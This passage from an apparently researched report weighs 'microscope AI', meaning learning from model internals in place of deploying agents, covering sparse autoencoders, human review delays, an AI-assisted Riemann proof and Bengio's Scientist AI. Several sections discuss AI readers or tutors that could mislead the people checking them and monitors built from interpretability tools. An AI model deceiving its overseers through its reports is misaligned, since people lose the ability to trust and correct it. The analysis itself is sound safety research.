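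Goodfire reports the results as AUROC, the probability that the test gives a randomly chosen patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person. Guessing gets 0.5, and a perfect test gets 1.

The simple classifier scored 0.78 on 25 people from a separate cohort. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.56, hardly better than guessing, to 0.95, which would be excellent. Adding methylation and an estimate of which cell types the fragments came from raised the score to 0.84, with an interval of 0.66 to 0.97. Used alone, those older kinds of marker scored only 0.55 and 0.54. But the interval for methylation alone reaches 0.79, so 25 people are too few to show which kind of marker is best. The combined classifier scored 0.51 on Parkinson's patients, no better than chance. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that the test isn't just detecting any brain disease.

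People seem to have lost little accuracy by replacing the full model with 11 numbers, judging by the best available figure. Decoding Bio's *BioByte 146* puts the full model's AUROC at about 0.82, slightly above the length-only classifier and slightly below the combined one. But that score probably comes from the original 81 people, whereas the simple classifiers were tested on a new cohort, and the differences are tiny compared with the uncertainty. The abstract of the preprint, *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades*, mentions high accuracy but gives no AUROC. The biotechnology news outlet GEN reported an 89% "success rate" for early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's together, rising to 97% with protein markers, but didn't explain what the rate measures.

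Caution is also warranted because Goodfire sells this kind of analysis. Its sales page, *Life Sciences*, calls the result the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data). Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection*, which presents Prima Mente as a customer, is more careful and notes that experimental validation is still under way. The research post acknowledges that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected instead of the disease.

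The researchers also learned fairly little from Pleiades. In effect, they got one tip, to look at fragment length, along with some hints about which lengths matter. They chose the seven measures themselves, partly from cancer research, where fragment length was already an active subject, and used ordinary statistics to pick the 11 that survived. Goodfire calls this "hypothesis triage", which seems about right. A good tip can still be very useful when, as at Prima Mente, there are thousands of possible markers and limited laboratory time to test them.

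### How often is the knowledge new?

Other projects have mostly recovered existing knowledge. MIT's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models* describes a study that applied sparse autoencoders to models trained on protein sequences. The researchers had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, compare the resulting features with what biologists already knew about each protein. The features most often matched protein families and certain functions, such as metabolic processes. This shows that the models learned real biology, but the method was bound to favour known properties of proteins, because a feature that tracked an unknown one would have had nothing to match.

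Goodfire and the Arc Institute examined the internals of Evo 2, a large model of DNA from across the living world, and found the tree of life represented as a geometric shape. That finding is impressive, but it doesn't necessarily teach biologists anything new about evolution. Goodfire's work with the Mayo Clinic was more practical. It used the internals of a genomics model to predict which genetic variants cause disease, and published predictions for all 4.2 million variants in ClinVar, a public database. Many of those predictions may be new and useful, but they are more like the output of a very good tool than a principle people can learn and apply elsewhere.

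In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders could find things that experts had already labelled, without being shown the labels. They chose known things because there are no labels to check an unknown fact against. In pictures of fish, the autoencoders' features picked out parts such as heads and fins. For pictures of *Heliconius* butterflies, the researchers ranked features by how well each one separated two lookalike subspecies, and the traits that experts use to tell them apart came out near the top. The researchers leave the discovery of unknown phenomena to future work.

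Their results also show how much the method can miss. On a standard collection of labelled photographs, a basic sparse autoencoder produced a reasonably good match for only 26% of the categories, though older techniques managed 8% or less. One refined version reached about 40%. These categories were things like people and toilets, and a reader with no list of what to expect would be unable to tell how many equally obvious things were missing.

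These findings are hard to turn into a rate of discovery. In the AlphaZero study, fewer than one concept in 40 was teachable, and about 73% of those passed the test for novelty. Studies designed around rediscovery, like the one on butterflies, can't produce a rate. The Alzheimer's result is the clearest case of scientists finding something they weren't looking for by examining a model's internals, but even there the new part was applying a measurement from cancer research to another disease.

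So far, experimental confirmation has come more easily to people who use a model's outputs than to those who look inside it. PROTON, a model of neurological disease, ranked pesticides by their likely toxicity to neurons and linked genetic risk factors for Parkinson's to genes that certain neurons need to survive. *Graph AI generates neurological hypotheses validated in molecular, organoid, and clinical systems* reports that its hypotheses held up in tests that included laboratory-grown tissue and clinical data. As far as the preprint's abstract shows, these hypotheses came from the model's predictions. That makes PROTON a tool AI, and suggests that scientists don't always need to look inside a model that takes no actions to learn from it.

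### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, argues that whatever you want to do by looking inside models, you can probably do better another way. On this view, researchers mostly use interpretability to explain behaviour that someone has already noticed by other means. The central idea of a "feature" is still fuzzy, and an advanced model may use concepts that can't be explained to a person.

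Segerie's best example is a study of how the smallest version of GPT-2, which is far smaller than current models, completes a certain kind of sentence with the right name. He estimates that understanding the full explanation would take a three-hour video, and it would cover only why the model prefers "Mary" to "John", not why it considers those two names at all.

Segerie mainly argues against the hope that interpretability will catch deceptive AI, and his objections carry less weight when the goal is scientific discovery. A biologist can ignore nearly all of a model's features and still find a useful one, while someone who wants to prove a model safe has to worry about everything they missed. The Alzheimer's study also partly answers the charge that interpretability only explains things after the fact, since Goodfire didn't expect fragment length to matter. But microscope AI needs a safety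 proof too, and Segerie considers exhaustive inspections like Hubinger's check for optimization out of reach. None of the discoveries described above depended on passing such a check.

Researchers who had hoped that sparse autoencoders would work also found disappointing results. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the features helped to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training data. They got better results from a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity directly and uses little compute. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

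Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) after trying 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They made the tasks harder by using scarce data and wrong labels, conditions in which they expected the autoencoders to have an advantage, but found none. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe being repeatedly "tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they found a strong enough method to compare against.

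In the Alzheimer's study, Goodfire compared fragment length with two older kinds of marker. A tougher comparison would be with a team that tried every standard measurement of DNA in blood without access to Pleiades. Cancer researchers were already using fragment length, so such a team might have tried it too. If the team had found the same 11 features, Pleiades would have saved some time but revealed nothing that researchers couldn't have found without it.

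Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, defend sparse autoencoders, arguing that they are most useful for finding concepts that researchers didn't already have in mind. In the tests that went badly, researchers knew which concept they wanted and used the autoencoder to detect it or to make a model express it. Simpler methods have an advantage at this. A probe, for example, can read the model's original activity, which contains more information than the autoencoder's reconstruction. But a probe can only find a concept that somebody has specified, while a sparse autoencoder produces a list of candidates without that. One of the paper's examples is finding out which qualities of a headline predict how many readers will click on it.

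This is a good reply, and it fits microscope AI well, because the proposal aims to learn what people don't already know. But Peng and colleagues count a concept as "unknown" if the researcher couldn't have named it in advance as the answer to the question, even if the concept itself is familiar. Everybody understands surprise, for instance, and the discovery is that surprise predicts clicks. Fragment length is a discovery of the same kind. A concept that no human has ever had is much harder to convey, and a list of features with short verbal labels is a poor way to do it. The AlphaZero study avoided this problem by teaching through examples.

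A more technical objection is that the features people find may not be the ones that affect the model's behavior. Researchers usually look for features that are active when the model behaves in a certain way. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows that scores based on this kind of correlation don't, in general, reveal what would happen if someone changed the feature. Ordinary inputs produce only some combinations of activity, so two models could behave identically on all of those inputs and still react differently to a change that produces a new combination.

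One of their examples uses a model completing the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". The model gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Switching off the feature that the discovery method ranked first made almost no difference, while switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403. The effect they want to measure is

α = E[Δ(H)ᵀ∇F(H)],

where H is the model's internal activity, Δ is the change someone makes to it, ∇F is how sensitive the output is to small changes, and E is the average over inputs. Researchers can calculate this directly from the network. When Guo and colleagues switched off single features, predictions of this kind got the direction of the effect right in 91–97% of cases. Predictions based on correlation did so in only 17–35%.

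This is a serious warning for anyone who wants to control a model, but how much it matters for scientific discovery depends on the question. Goodfire used gradients to find the features behind the Alzheimer's predictions, so its choice of features is less exposed to the objection. With the butterflies, it hardly matters whether the model relies on a given feature, because an expert can check the wings for the trait. The danger is greatest when nobody can easily check the claim against the world and people trust it because the model seems to "believe" it. A chief executive who read a forecast of next year's economy from a model's features would be in roughly that position.

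Researchers can also look inside models without sparse autoencoders. The AlphaZero study didn't use them, and newer tools translate internal activity directly into text. Developers could also train models to be easier to read, with some loss of performance. The dispute is therefore only about sparse autoencoders, though much of the recent work on scientific discovery relies on them.

### How much of a model's knowledge gets through?

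A restrained developer needs people to learn enough from a model to compete with someone who uses it directly. In chess, the four grandmasters fell well short of this. After their training, they still disagreed with AlphaZero on 28 of 52 puzzles, and the best of them missed five of 12. They were some of the strongest players in the world, studying concepts that the researchers had selected for being teachable. A rival free to use AlphaZero could play its move every time without any training.

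The blood test is more encouraging than the chess example, since the 11 features may work about as well as the full model. The difference probably lies in the kind of knowledge. The useful part of what Pleiades had learned about Alzheimer's seems to come down to a few measurements, and once people knew what to measure, a conventional program could use them. A chess concept can't simply become a rule in a program, because a player has to recognize when it applies and weigh it against everything else on the board. Much of AlphaZero's strength also comes from calculation that no human could carry out.

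Reading knowledge out of a model should therefore be easiest when the knowledge is compact and easy to check. The approach suits parts of medicine and biology, where much of a model might be irrelevant but finding one overlooked variable could justify the effort. It is less promising for skills that consist of thousands of small judgements, including most programming.

Prima Mente could both use Pleiades and understand it. GEN reported that the company was running the model in a clinical study at 15 British sites. The company also had Goodfire's analysis of why the model worked. A developer limited to the analysis could offer the 11-feature test, but patients wouldn't benefit from each new version of the model until people had interpreted it.

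Knowledge about how to do AI research could be easy or hard to extract from a model. A predictor trained on the records of many past experiments might have learned a few simple regularities about which designs work, and a laboratory that found them could save a lot of computing power. If its knowledge were more like AlphaZero's sense of a position, even the best researchers would absorb only part of it. None of these studies tried to extract knowledge about how to build better AI, which is the knowledge that matters most for keeping pace.

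## How much do human readers slow things down, and could AI do the reading?

People have to complete four steps before a restrained developer can benefit from knowledge inside a model. They find some structure in the model's internal activity, work out what it represents, check that this is true of the world, and act on it. In the Alzheimer's study, Goodfire found and understood a pattern in the lengths of DNA fragments and began to check it. Acting on it would mean giving doctors a test they can order.

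Computers already do most of the work of finding knowledge in a model, for example by training sparse autoencoders. In microscope AI, people must do the understanding themselves. Checking the knowledge can take minutes or years, depending on the subject. Acting on it is quick if a programmer can build it into ordinary software, but slow if people have to make thousands of decisions themselves. Rivals who deploy agents also have to check and act, but they can skip the understanding whenever a model's answers prove reliable without it.

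### What a slow step costs

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that speeding up part of a job helps less than people expect, because the rest takes as long as it did before. Engineers now write Amdahl's law as

S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s),

where p is the share of the original work that gets faster, s is how many times faster it gets, and S is the speed-up of the whole job.

Suppose a project would once have taken people 100 days, and AI does its part 50 times faster. If people still have to do 20 percent of the original work, that takes 20 days and AI does the rest in 1.6, so the project takes 21.6 days and S is about 4.6. If people have to do only 2 percent, the project takes just under four days and S is about 25. A rival that needs no human work finishes in two days. These numbers are only an illustration, because nobody has measured how much of the work microscope AI would leave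 to people.

The gap widens as AI improves. If the AI becomes ten times faster again, the rival finishes in about five hours, while the developer with 20 days of human work still needs a little over 20 days. The rival's speed advantage grows from 11 times to 100 times, which would erase almost any lead.

Few projects consist entirely of work that AI can speed up, though, which helps the restrained developer. Suppose a drug takes 100 months to develop, and 50 of those are spent waiting to see how patients fare. The rival does the other 50 months of work in one and finishes in 51. A restrained developer whose staff must do 20 months of that work by hand finishes in just under 71. The rival is now only 1.4 times faster, although neither its AI nor the amount of work the restrained developer does by hand has changed. This is why drug discovery looked like one of the better cases for reading knowledge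 out of models, while programming, which involves almost no unavoidable waiting, looked like one of the worst.

Amdahl's law also assumes that the amount of human work stays the same, which may be wrong in either direction. A hundred biologists can examine a hundred features at once, so a rich developer could speed up the reading somewhat by hiring more readers. But somebody still has to combine their findings, and there is more to read in a model that contains more knowledge.

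### What people add when they stay involved

The delay would be easier to justify if people reliably improved the results. In chess they once did. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament that allowed any kind of help, beating grandmasters who also used programs. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion who had promoted this kind of chess, concluded in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that working well with the machines had mattered more than strength at chess. The advantage of adding a person faded within a few years as the programs improved.

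Other fields show a similar pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them helped when people were better than the AI and made results worse when the AI was better. The losses were mostly in decision-making tasks, and there were signs of gains in tasks that involved creating content, such as text or images.

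Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, so the unfavourable case has probably become more common. But the experiments tested something different from microscope AI. Participants usually saw the AI's answer and decided whether to accept it, so the experiments mainly measured how well people can tell when a machine is wrong. A biologist who learns from a model that fragment length matters has gained knowledge rather than an answer to accept or reject, and she may do better work for years without consulting the model again.

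Reading what AI produces also takes time, and people misjudge how much. In early 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. Some of the extra time went on reviewing and correcting the AI's code. By early 2026 METR thought newer tools were probably saving time, but it had trouble measuring the effect because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for an experiment.

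One way to reduce the delay is to review less as evidence builds up. In October 2026, Becker's Hospital Review described a Utah pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions afterwards, so patients don't have to wait for them. After that, they check a weekly sample. If the sample stays the same size while the number of patients grows, the human share of the work falls towards zero and Amdahl's law limits the speed very little.

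This works for acne because the AI chooses from a short list of topical treatments and the cases resemble one another. If it handled the first 500 well, it will probably handle the next one well too. Discoveries inside a model are much less alike. Five hundred correct findings would be good evidence that the interpretability tools work, but the next finding might concern a different part of the model and a different science. A patient can also use a prescription that no doctor has read, but a developer who follows microscope AI can't use a finding until somebody understands it.

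### A proof that people are still reading

Mathematics now has an extreme case of AI producing results faster than people can read them. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, began serious work on a proof with the company's AI, Claude, on October 6, 2026, and had the result by mid-November. On November 20 he released 17,374,215 lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

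The checking was quick. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the maintainers of Lean and its main mathematics library certified the proof the next day. When Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran his own checks, one independent program accepted all 17 million lines in just over three minutes, and another took about 28 minutes.

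People had little to read at this stage. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* explains that Lean confirms that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. Somebody still has to check that this statement really is the Riemann hypothesis, but a small program called a kernel can check everything below it. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

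Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the result, told Hindustan Times (*AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*) that mathematicians "know the proof is correct, but we just don’t know what the proof is". Alpöge wrote that Claude had "far outpaced" him near the end, and warned that his own summary of some parts of the proof might make no sense.

AI has helped with this too. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published a version of about 300,000 lines meant to be readable and a compact one of about 76,000. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has used three AI systems to help write a 265-page account of the ideas, though parts of it are still missing. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* says Rubinstein explains the main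 argument in 15 steps, and mentions two much longer write-ups, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI did much of the work on both, and no independent mathematician has yet reviewed either in full.

| Step | Who did it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the proof | Alpöge and Claude | About six weeks |
| Checking it | Volunteers with proof-checking software | One day |
| Shortening it to 76,000 lines | Sernau and colleagues with Claude | Five days from the release |
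| Understanding it | Mathematicians, with help from AI | Months, perhaps years |

The last estimate is uncertain. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* expects mathematicians to spend the next few months on the proof, while Hindustan Times says it could take years. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London thinks mathematicians working together could get a readable version below 10,000 pages and possibly below 1,000, according to HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*. Alpöge's letter, reproduced in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, predicts that others will massively simplify the argument, probably very soon. By early December, Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reported that Fields Medal winners, at least, were starting to understand it.

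It could still take much longer than anyone expects. In 1978 Roger Apéry presented a proof that ζ(3), a value of the same zeta function, can't be written as a fraction of whole numbers. Other mathematicians filled in the details within a few months, and many expected similar results for other values within a year or two. But nobody really understood where Apéry's formulas had come from, so nobody could adapt them. According to Quanta Magazine's *Rational or Not?* (2025), three mathematicians finally turned his approach into a powerful general method more than four decades after his proof.

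That was the drawback of a proof nobody understood when people had to do all the work of extending it, but they may no longer have to. On November 29, nine days after Alpöge's release, the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended his method to a wider family of zeta functions. Its code assumes three outside theorems, and Root.cz notes that somebody still has to confirm that it states them correctly. If the extension holds up, researchers with AI will have built on the proof before most mathematicians could follow it, and a field that waited for people to understand the proof first would already have been one result behind.

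### What a network lacks that a proof has

Mathematicians can use the proven Riemann hypothesis without understanding the proof. Many papers assume the hypothesis, and their conclusions now hold. The delay in understanding deprives mathematicians only of insight and perhaps some new methods.

Knowledge read from a network usually comes without that guarantee. "Shorter fragments mean a higher risk of Alzheimer's" is a claim about people's blood, so logic alone can't confirm it. Somebody has to collect samples, exclude other explanations, and wait. Hindustan Times makes a similar point about medicine and materials science, where software can't certify an answer that nobody can explain. That may be slightly too strong, because a trial can show that a drug works before anyone knows how. But a trial takes years, and until it ends, understanding why a claim should be true is often the best reason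 to trust it. That understanding also helps people judge which groups of patients a marker might fail in.

A network is also harder to read than a proof because it isn't arranged as an argument. Even the 17 million lines of Lean consist of explicit steps that follow from earlier ones, and mathematicians have someone to ask about them. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that Terence Tao mentioned as a consolation that the proof has a human author. When researchers open up a predictor, they get a vast table of numbers that no person composed. But they don't have to understand all of it, as they would with a proof, because a biologist can take one useful feature and ignore the rest.

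The Riemann case also suggests a way to loosen the rule. A developer that followed microscope AI strictly couldn't use Claude's proof, because a proof is an output. But people can accept a machine-checked proof without trusting the model that wrote it, because the kernel would reject a false one. A developer that allowed only outputs checked this way would keep much of the safety and avoid the reading delay in mathematics and in software where programmers can state exactly what a program should do. It would still need a model that can produce such proofs, and Claude, which produced this one, is an agent trained to get things done.

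### Getting AI to read AI

If people read too slowly, machines could read for them, and the simplest way is automated labelling. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. For each neuron, GPT-4 received text marked with the neuron's activity at each word and wrote a short description of what seemed to activate it. GPT-4 then used only that description to predict the neuron's activity on other text. The description's score depended on how closely the prediction matched the real activity, with 1 as a perfect score. Only a little over 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8.

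Researchers then applied the same idea to the features that sparse autoencoders produce. The results looked better at first, but Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that teams mapping the same model found different features, and that labels that seemed precise turned out to be loose. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any text that was vaguely religious or full of awe, and sometimes to unrelated text. Automated labelling removes most of the human work from the understanding step, but if the labels are often wrong, it adds work to the checking step.

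Nick Cammarata, who coined the term "microscope AI" and now works at Goodfire, thinks the methods were the problem. In October 2026 he argued that large language models are much tidier inside than researchers had believed, and that most neurons represent one central concept and closely related ones. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) have one main job. If this is right, people could read neurons directly and would need sparse autoencoders less. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi calls the result important but warns against comparing the 90% with an older figure of 1.7%, because the two measure different things. He also notes that the most excited reactions came from outside the field, while several interpretability researchers thought the work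 was merely fine.

Modern models have millions of neurons. Even if each had one clear meaning, a person spending one minute on each would need about eight working years to read a million of them.

Newer tools translate a model's internal activity directly into sentences instead of examining it neuron by neuron. Anthropic has worked on "activation oracles", language models trained to answer questions about their own activity. A researcher can ask what the model was representing at a given moment and get an answer in English. Anthropic has also published research on natural language autoencoders, which it describes as turning Claude's thoughts into text. An autoencoder compresses its input and is trained to rebuild it from the compressed version, which in this case is text. If a second network can rebuild the original activity from the text, the text must contain much of its information.

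That test is useful, but it shows only that another network can get the information out of the text. A person might read the same text quite differently. A sentence could mislead people and still contain a word or phrase that lets the second network recover the information.

Translation into text works well enough that it has changed what Anthropic's researchers work on. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) announced that the company's interpretability team would stop focusing on a full explanation of neural networks, which had proved difficult, and turn to safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. Translation was proving more tractable, and Anthropic already builds monitors for its working systems with such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main defence. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel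 Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, had earlier described a similar shift towards tasks where researchers can test whether their methods help with the safety problems of today's models.

This is a mixed result for microscope AI. A biologist who could query a predictor's internals in English would save a lot of time. But to carry out Hubinger's safety check, developers would need something close to the complete account that Anthropic's team has now set aside.

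### A model that explains itself

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes making the model an active teacher. Older methods treat the model as a passive object of study. In agentic interpretability, a person has a long conversation with the model, which works out what that person knows and adjusts its explanations to suit. In the AlphaZero study, which Been Kim also worked on, a tutor of this kind might have helped the grandmasters more than a fixed set of puzzles did. The aim is to help people learn concepts that no human has had before, so that they don't keep falling further behind.

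The method gives up some completeness, because the person may never learn about things that don't come up in conversation. It is also hard to evaluate. The learner's answers shape what the model does next, so researchers can't easily tell whether a good result comes from the model's explanation or the student's ability. Kim and colleagues accept that the method is less suitable where the stakes are high and the model might be deceptive.

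Byrnes liked predictors because they need not model how their outputs affect people, but a good tutor has to model those effects. It keeps track of what the student believes and chooses its words to change those beliefs. This is the fastest way for a person to learn if the model is honest, but a dishonest model could use the same abilities to mislead the student.

Some researchers have begun to leave out the human reader. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) notes that people spent decades making statistical models easier for humans to read, and tries to make them easier for AI agents to read instead. Other language models score the results for readability. The statistical models that scored best also tended to be the most useful to agents in later tasks, but it is unclear whether people would find them any easier to read. This hardly matters to a developer with agents, but a restrained developer could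 end up with interpretability tools designed for agents rather than people.

### Will a useful network always exceed our understanding?

Some people doubt that any reader could catch up. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* repeats its author's suspicion from 2024 that neural networks may never be perfectly explainable in a way that satisfies human reason. It also quotes Olah as saying that a large part of what networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

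A stronger version of this claim makes it true by definition. If somebody understood everything a network did, they could write an ordinary program to do the same thing, and nobody would need the network. So any network still worth running must contain knowledge its readers lack. On this view, a restrained developer will always have less to work with than its rivals, because it can use only the part of the network that people have understood, while its rivals can use all of it.

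The Alzheimer's study supports this argument but also shows its limits. With the 11-feature test, people may no longer need Pleiades for that one narrow task, but the model presumably contains much more about human DNA that nobody has extracted.

People can also learn a network's general principles without understanding every detail. Hyperdimensional compares networks to steam engines, which worked long before anyone could explain them. Studying the engines eventually led to thermodynamics, a handful of laws that helped engineers build much better ones. If a predictor's knowledge about cells or economies also reduces to a few laws, readers could gain a lot from a small part of it. If it consists of millions of special cases, as knowledge of a language mostly does, rivals who simply run the network keep their advantage.

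### Who checks the reader?

An AI reader that removed most of the delay would have to be an agent. Suppose a laboratory wants to know what a new predictor has learned about training neural networks. A simple labelling tool will produce a million short descriptions, but people will still have to decide which ones matter, which are wrong and how they fit together, so most of the delay will remain. To remove it, the laboratory needs a reader that makes these decisions itself, by choosing where to look, forming a hypothesis, changing something inside the network to test it, noticing a flaw, trying again, and finally writing a two-page report.

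The laboratory could limit this agent to examining a network and writing reports, which would make it much less dangerous than an agent that can run programs anywhere in the company. But it could still do harm through its reports alone, because people will act on them. Checking every report thoroughly would bring back the delay. Without those checks, people would be relying on a capable AI's word, which microscope AI was supposed to make unnecessary.

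They could check a sample, as the doctors in Utah do. Sampling is a good way to catch honest mistakes, which turn up in the sample about as often as elsewhere. But if an AI reader misleads people only on the few questions where it has something to gain, a sample will probably miss those questions.

Using several AI readers might help, much as mathematicians gain confidence from checking proofs with several versions of Lean's kernel. But AI readers are less independent than those kernels, since developers train them in similar ways on much the same data. Agreement among three readers about a feature is better evidence than one reader's judgment, but all three may make the same mistake.

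A more promising approach is to use an AI reader that is weaker than the model it reads. Smaller AIs did much of the early mapping of features, and a developer can test a small, well-understood model more thoroughly than a large new one. But a weak reader may miss whatever is too subtle for it, and it is most likely to miss the most valuable knowledge, which neither people nor older models have.

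How serious this is depends on the subject. If a reader reports that fragment length predicts Alzheimer's, a laboratory can test the claim on new blood samples, whether it came from an agent, a person or a guess. But if the reader reports that a certain change to the training process will make the next model safer, a wrong report could do damage before anyone found out. Unfortunately, a developer racing its rivals would most want to act quickly on the second kind of claim.

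### Bengio's Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes the most ambitious attempt to escape the dilemma. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that would be highly intelligent without being an agent. In June 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, launched the non-profit LawZero to develop it, with about $30 million in funding. In early 2026 he told Fortune that the work had made him considerably more optimistic about finding a technical solution to the dangers of AI.

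Scientist AI has two parts. One is a world model that comes up with theories to explain the data it has seen. The other answers questions by using those theories, and gives its answers as probabilities. It doesn't settle on the most likely theory, but takes all of them into account in proportion to how well the data supports them:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data),

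where the sum runs over all the theories.

Suppose somebody asks whether a proposed action would cause serious harm. Under one theory, which has a 70% chance of being right, the risk is 1%. Under the other, which has a 30% chance, the risk is 40%. A system that relied only on the more likely theory would report a risk of 1%. Scientist AI would weight each theory by its probability and report 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.40, or about 13%.

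Bengio and colleagues expect the system to be safe because each question has, in principle, one correct probability given the data. An agent trained on rewards may find many ways to score well, including some its developers would hate. A system trained to approach the one correct answer has no room for goals of its own, and more computation should bring it closer to that answer. People could then rely on its answers without examining its internals every time. In this report's terms it would be a tool AI, since its answers are outputs, but it is designed to lack goals of its own, which is what makes a predictor attractive.

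There are reasons to doubt that this would work. The safety argument applies to the exact answer, which no computer can calculate because the sum covers an astronomical number of possible theories. A neural network has to approximate it, and how far the argument applies to the approximation depends on where the errors are. To find them, people would have to go back to inspecting a network they don't fully understand. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably also expect the system to become more agent-like as developers made it more effective.

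Even a perfect Scientist AI would be easy to turn into an agent. A short program could list possible actions, query the AI for the one most likely to achieve some goal, carry it out, and repeat. Predictors have the same problem with Barak's "light adapter". LawZero could keep its own system from being used this way, but couldn't stop a rival who had a copy.

Gwern's economic argument also applies, and Bengio and colleagues don't assume that everyone will give up agents. One of the main uses they propose for Scientist AI is a guardrail that estimates the chance that an agent's next action will do harm and blocks the action if the chance is too high. That could make the world safer, and LawZero may find it easier to persuade companies to adopt a guardrail than to stop using agents. But a good guardrail would be awkward for a restrained developer, because it would remove some of the danger that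 made restraint worthwhile and leave rivals with most of their speed.

As a source of knowledge, Scientist AI would do most of the work of finding and understanding information, but people would still choose the questions and act on the answers. Suppose this cut the human part of the 100-day project from 20 days to two. The restrained developer would then need about four days instead of almost 22, and the rival would still need two.

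## How large is the price of forgoing agents?

Besides needing human readers, a developer that uses microscope AI may have to pay more to train a model that people can read, and it gives up whatever agents could have done for it. The fullest estimate of what is lost by forgoing agents covers a whole economy rather than one laboratory. Sytsma (2025), in the RAND study *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, finds that an economy with agents would on average be 3.55 times as large in 2045 as one that used AI only as a tool. A few extraordinary simulations account for much of that gap, and in a typical simulation the ratio is nearer 1.65.

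### The parts of the tax

Jan Leike's three alignment taxes fall very unevenly on a developer who forgoes agents. The performance tax is the loss of the work that agents would have done. The development tax is the expense of making a model readable. The third tax is delay, which comes mostly from the time people take to read what the model knows, and it recurs with every new finding.

Ordinary safety training is a smaller handicap than forgoing agents. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike guesses that turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, cost 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. The process took about nine months at first, and OpenAI later cut that to about three. Most customers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, so for them the performance tax was negative.

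A developer can bear a larger tax if it isn't competing for customers. Leike thinks that even 10% could be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch AI suppliers. For research on making AI safe, where developers don't need to undercut each other, he thinks a tax of ten or even a hundred times the original cost might be acceptable. If this research would cost 1% of a new model's development budget without any tax, a 1,000% tax would raise that to only 11%. So a laboratory that reads models to learn about AI safety can afford methods that would be too expensive for a company selling software.

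According to the EA Forum's entry on the "alignment tax", Paul Christiano distinguishes between getting developers to accept the tax and reducing it. Interpretability researchers have been working on reducing it, with mixed results.

### What a readable model costs

Ordinary networks are hard to read partly because each neuron is connected to many others. To prevent this, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models at OpenAI on Python code and forced most of the connections to zero during training (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). The sparsest models kept about one connection in a thousand.

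The researchers then looked for the smallest part of each network that could do a simple task, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. Across 20 tasks, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The quotation circuit needed nine connections. Another circuit measured how deeply a list was nested by averaging over the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that a very long list would make the model get the depth wrong, and it did. Few interpretability results are that complete, but each of the three circuits they studied closely took about a day of a researcher's time, and all three did only beginner-level programming tasks.

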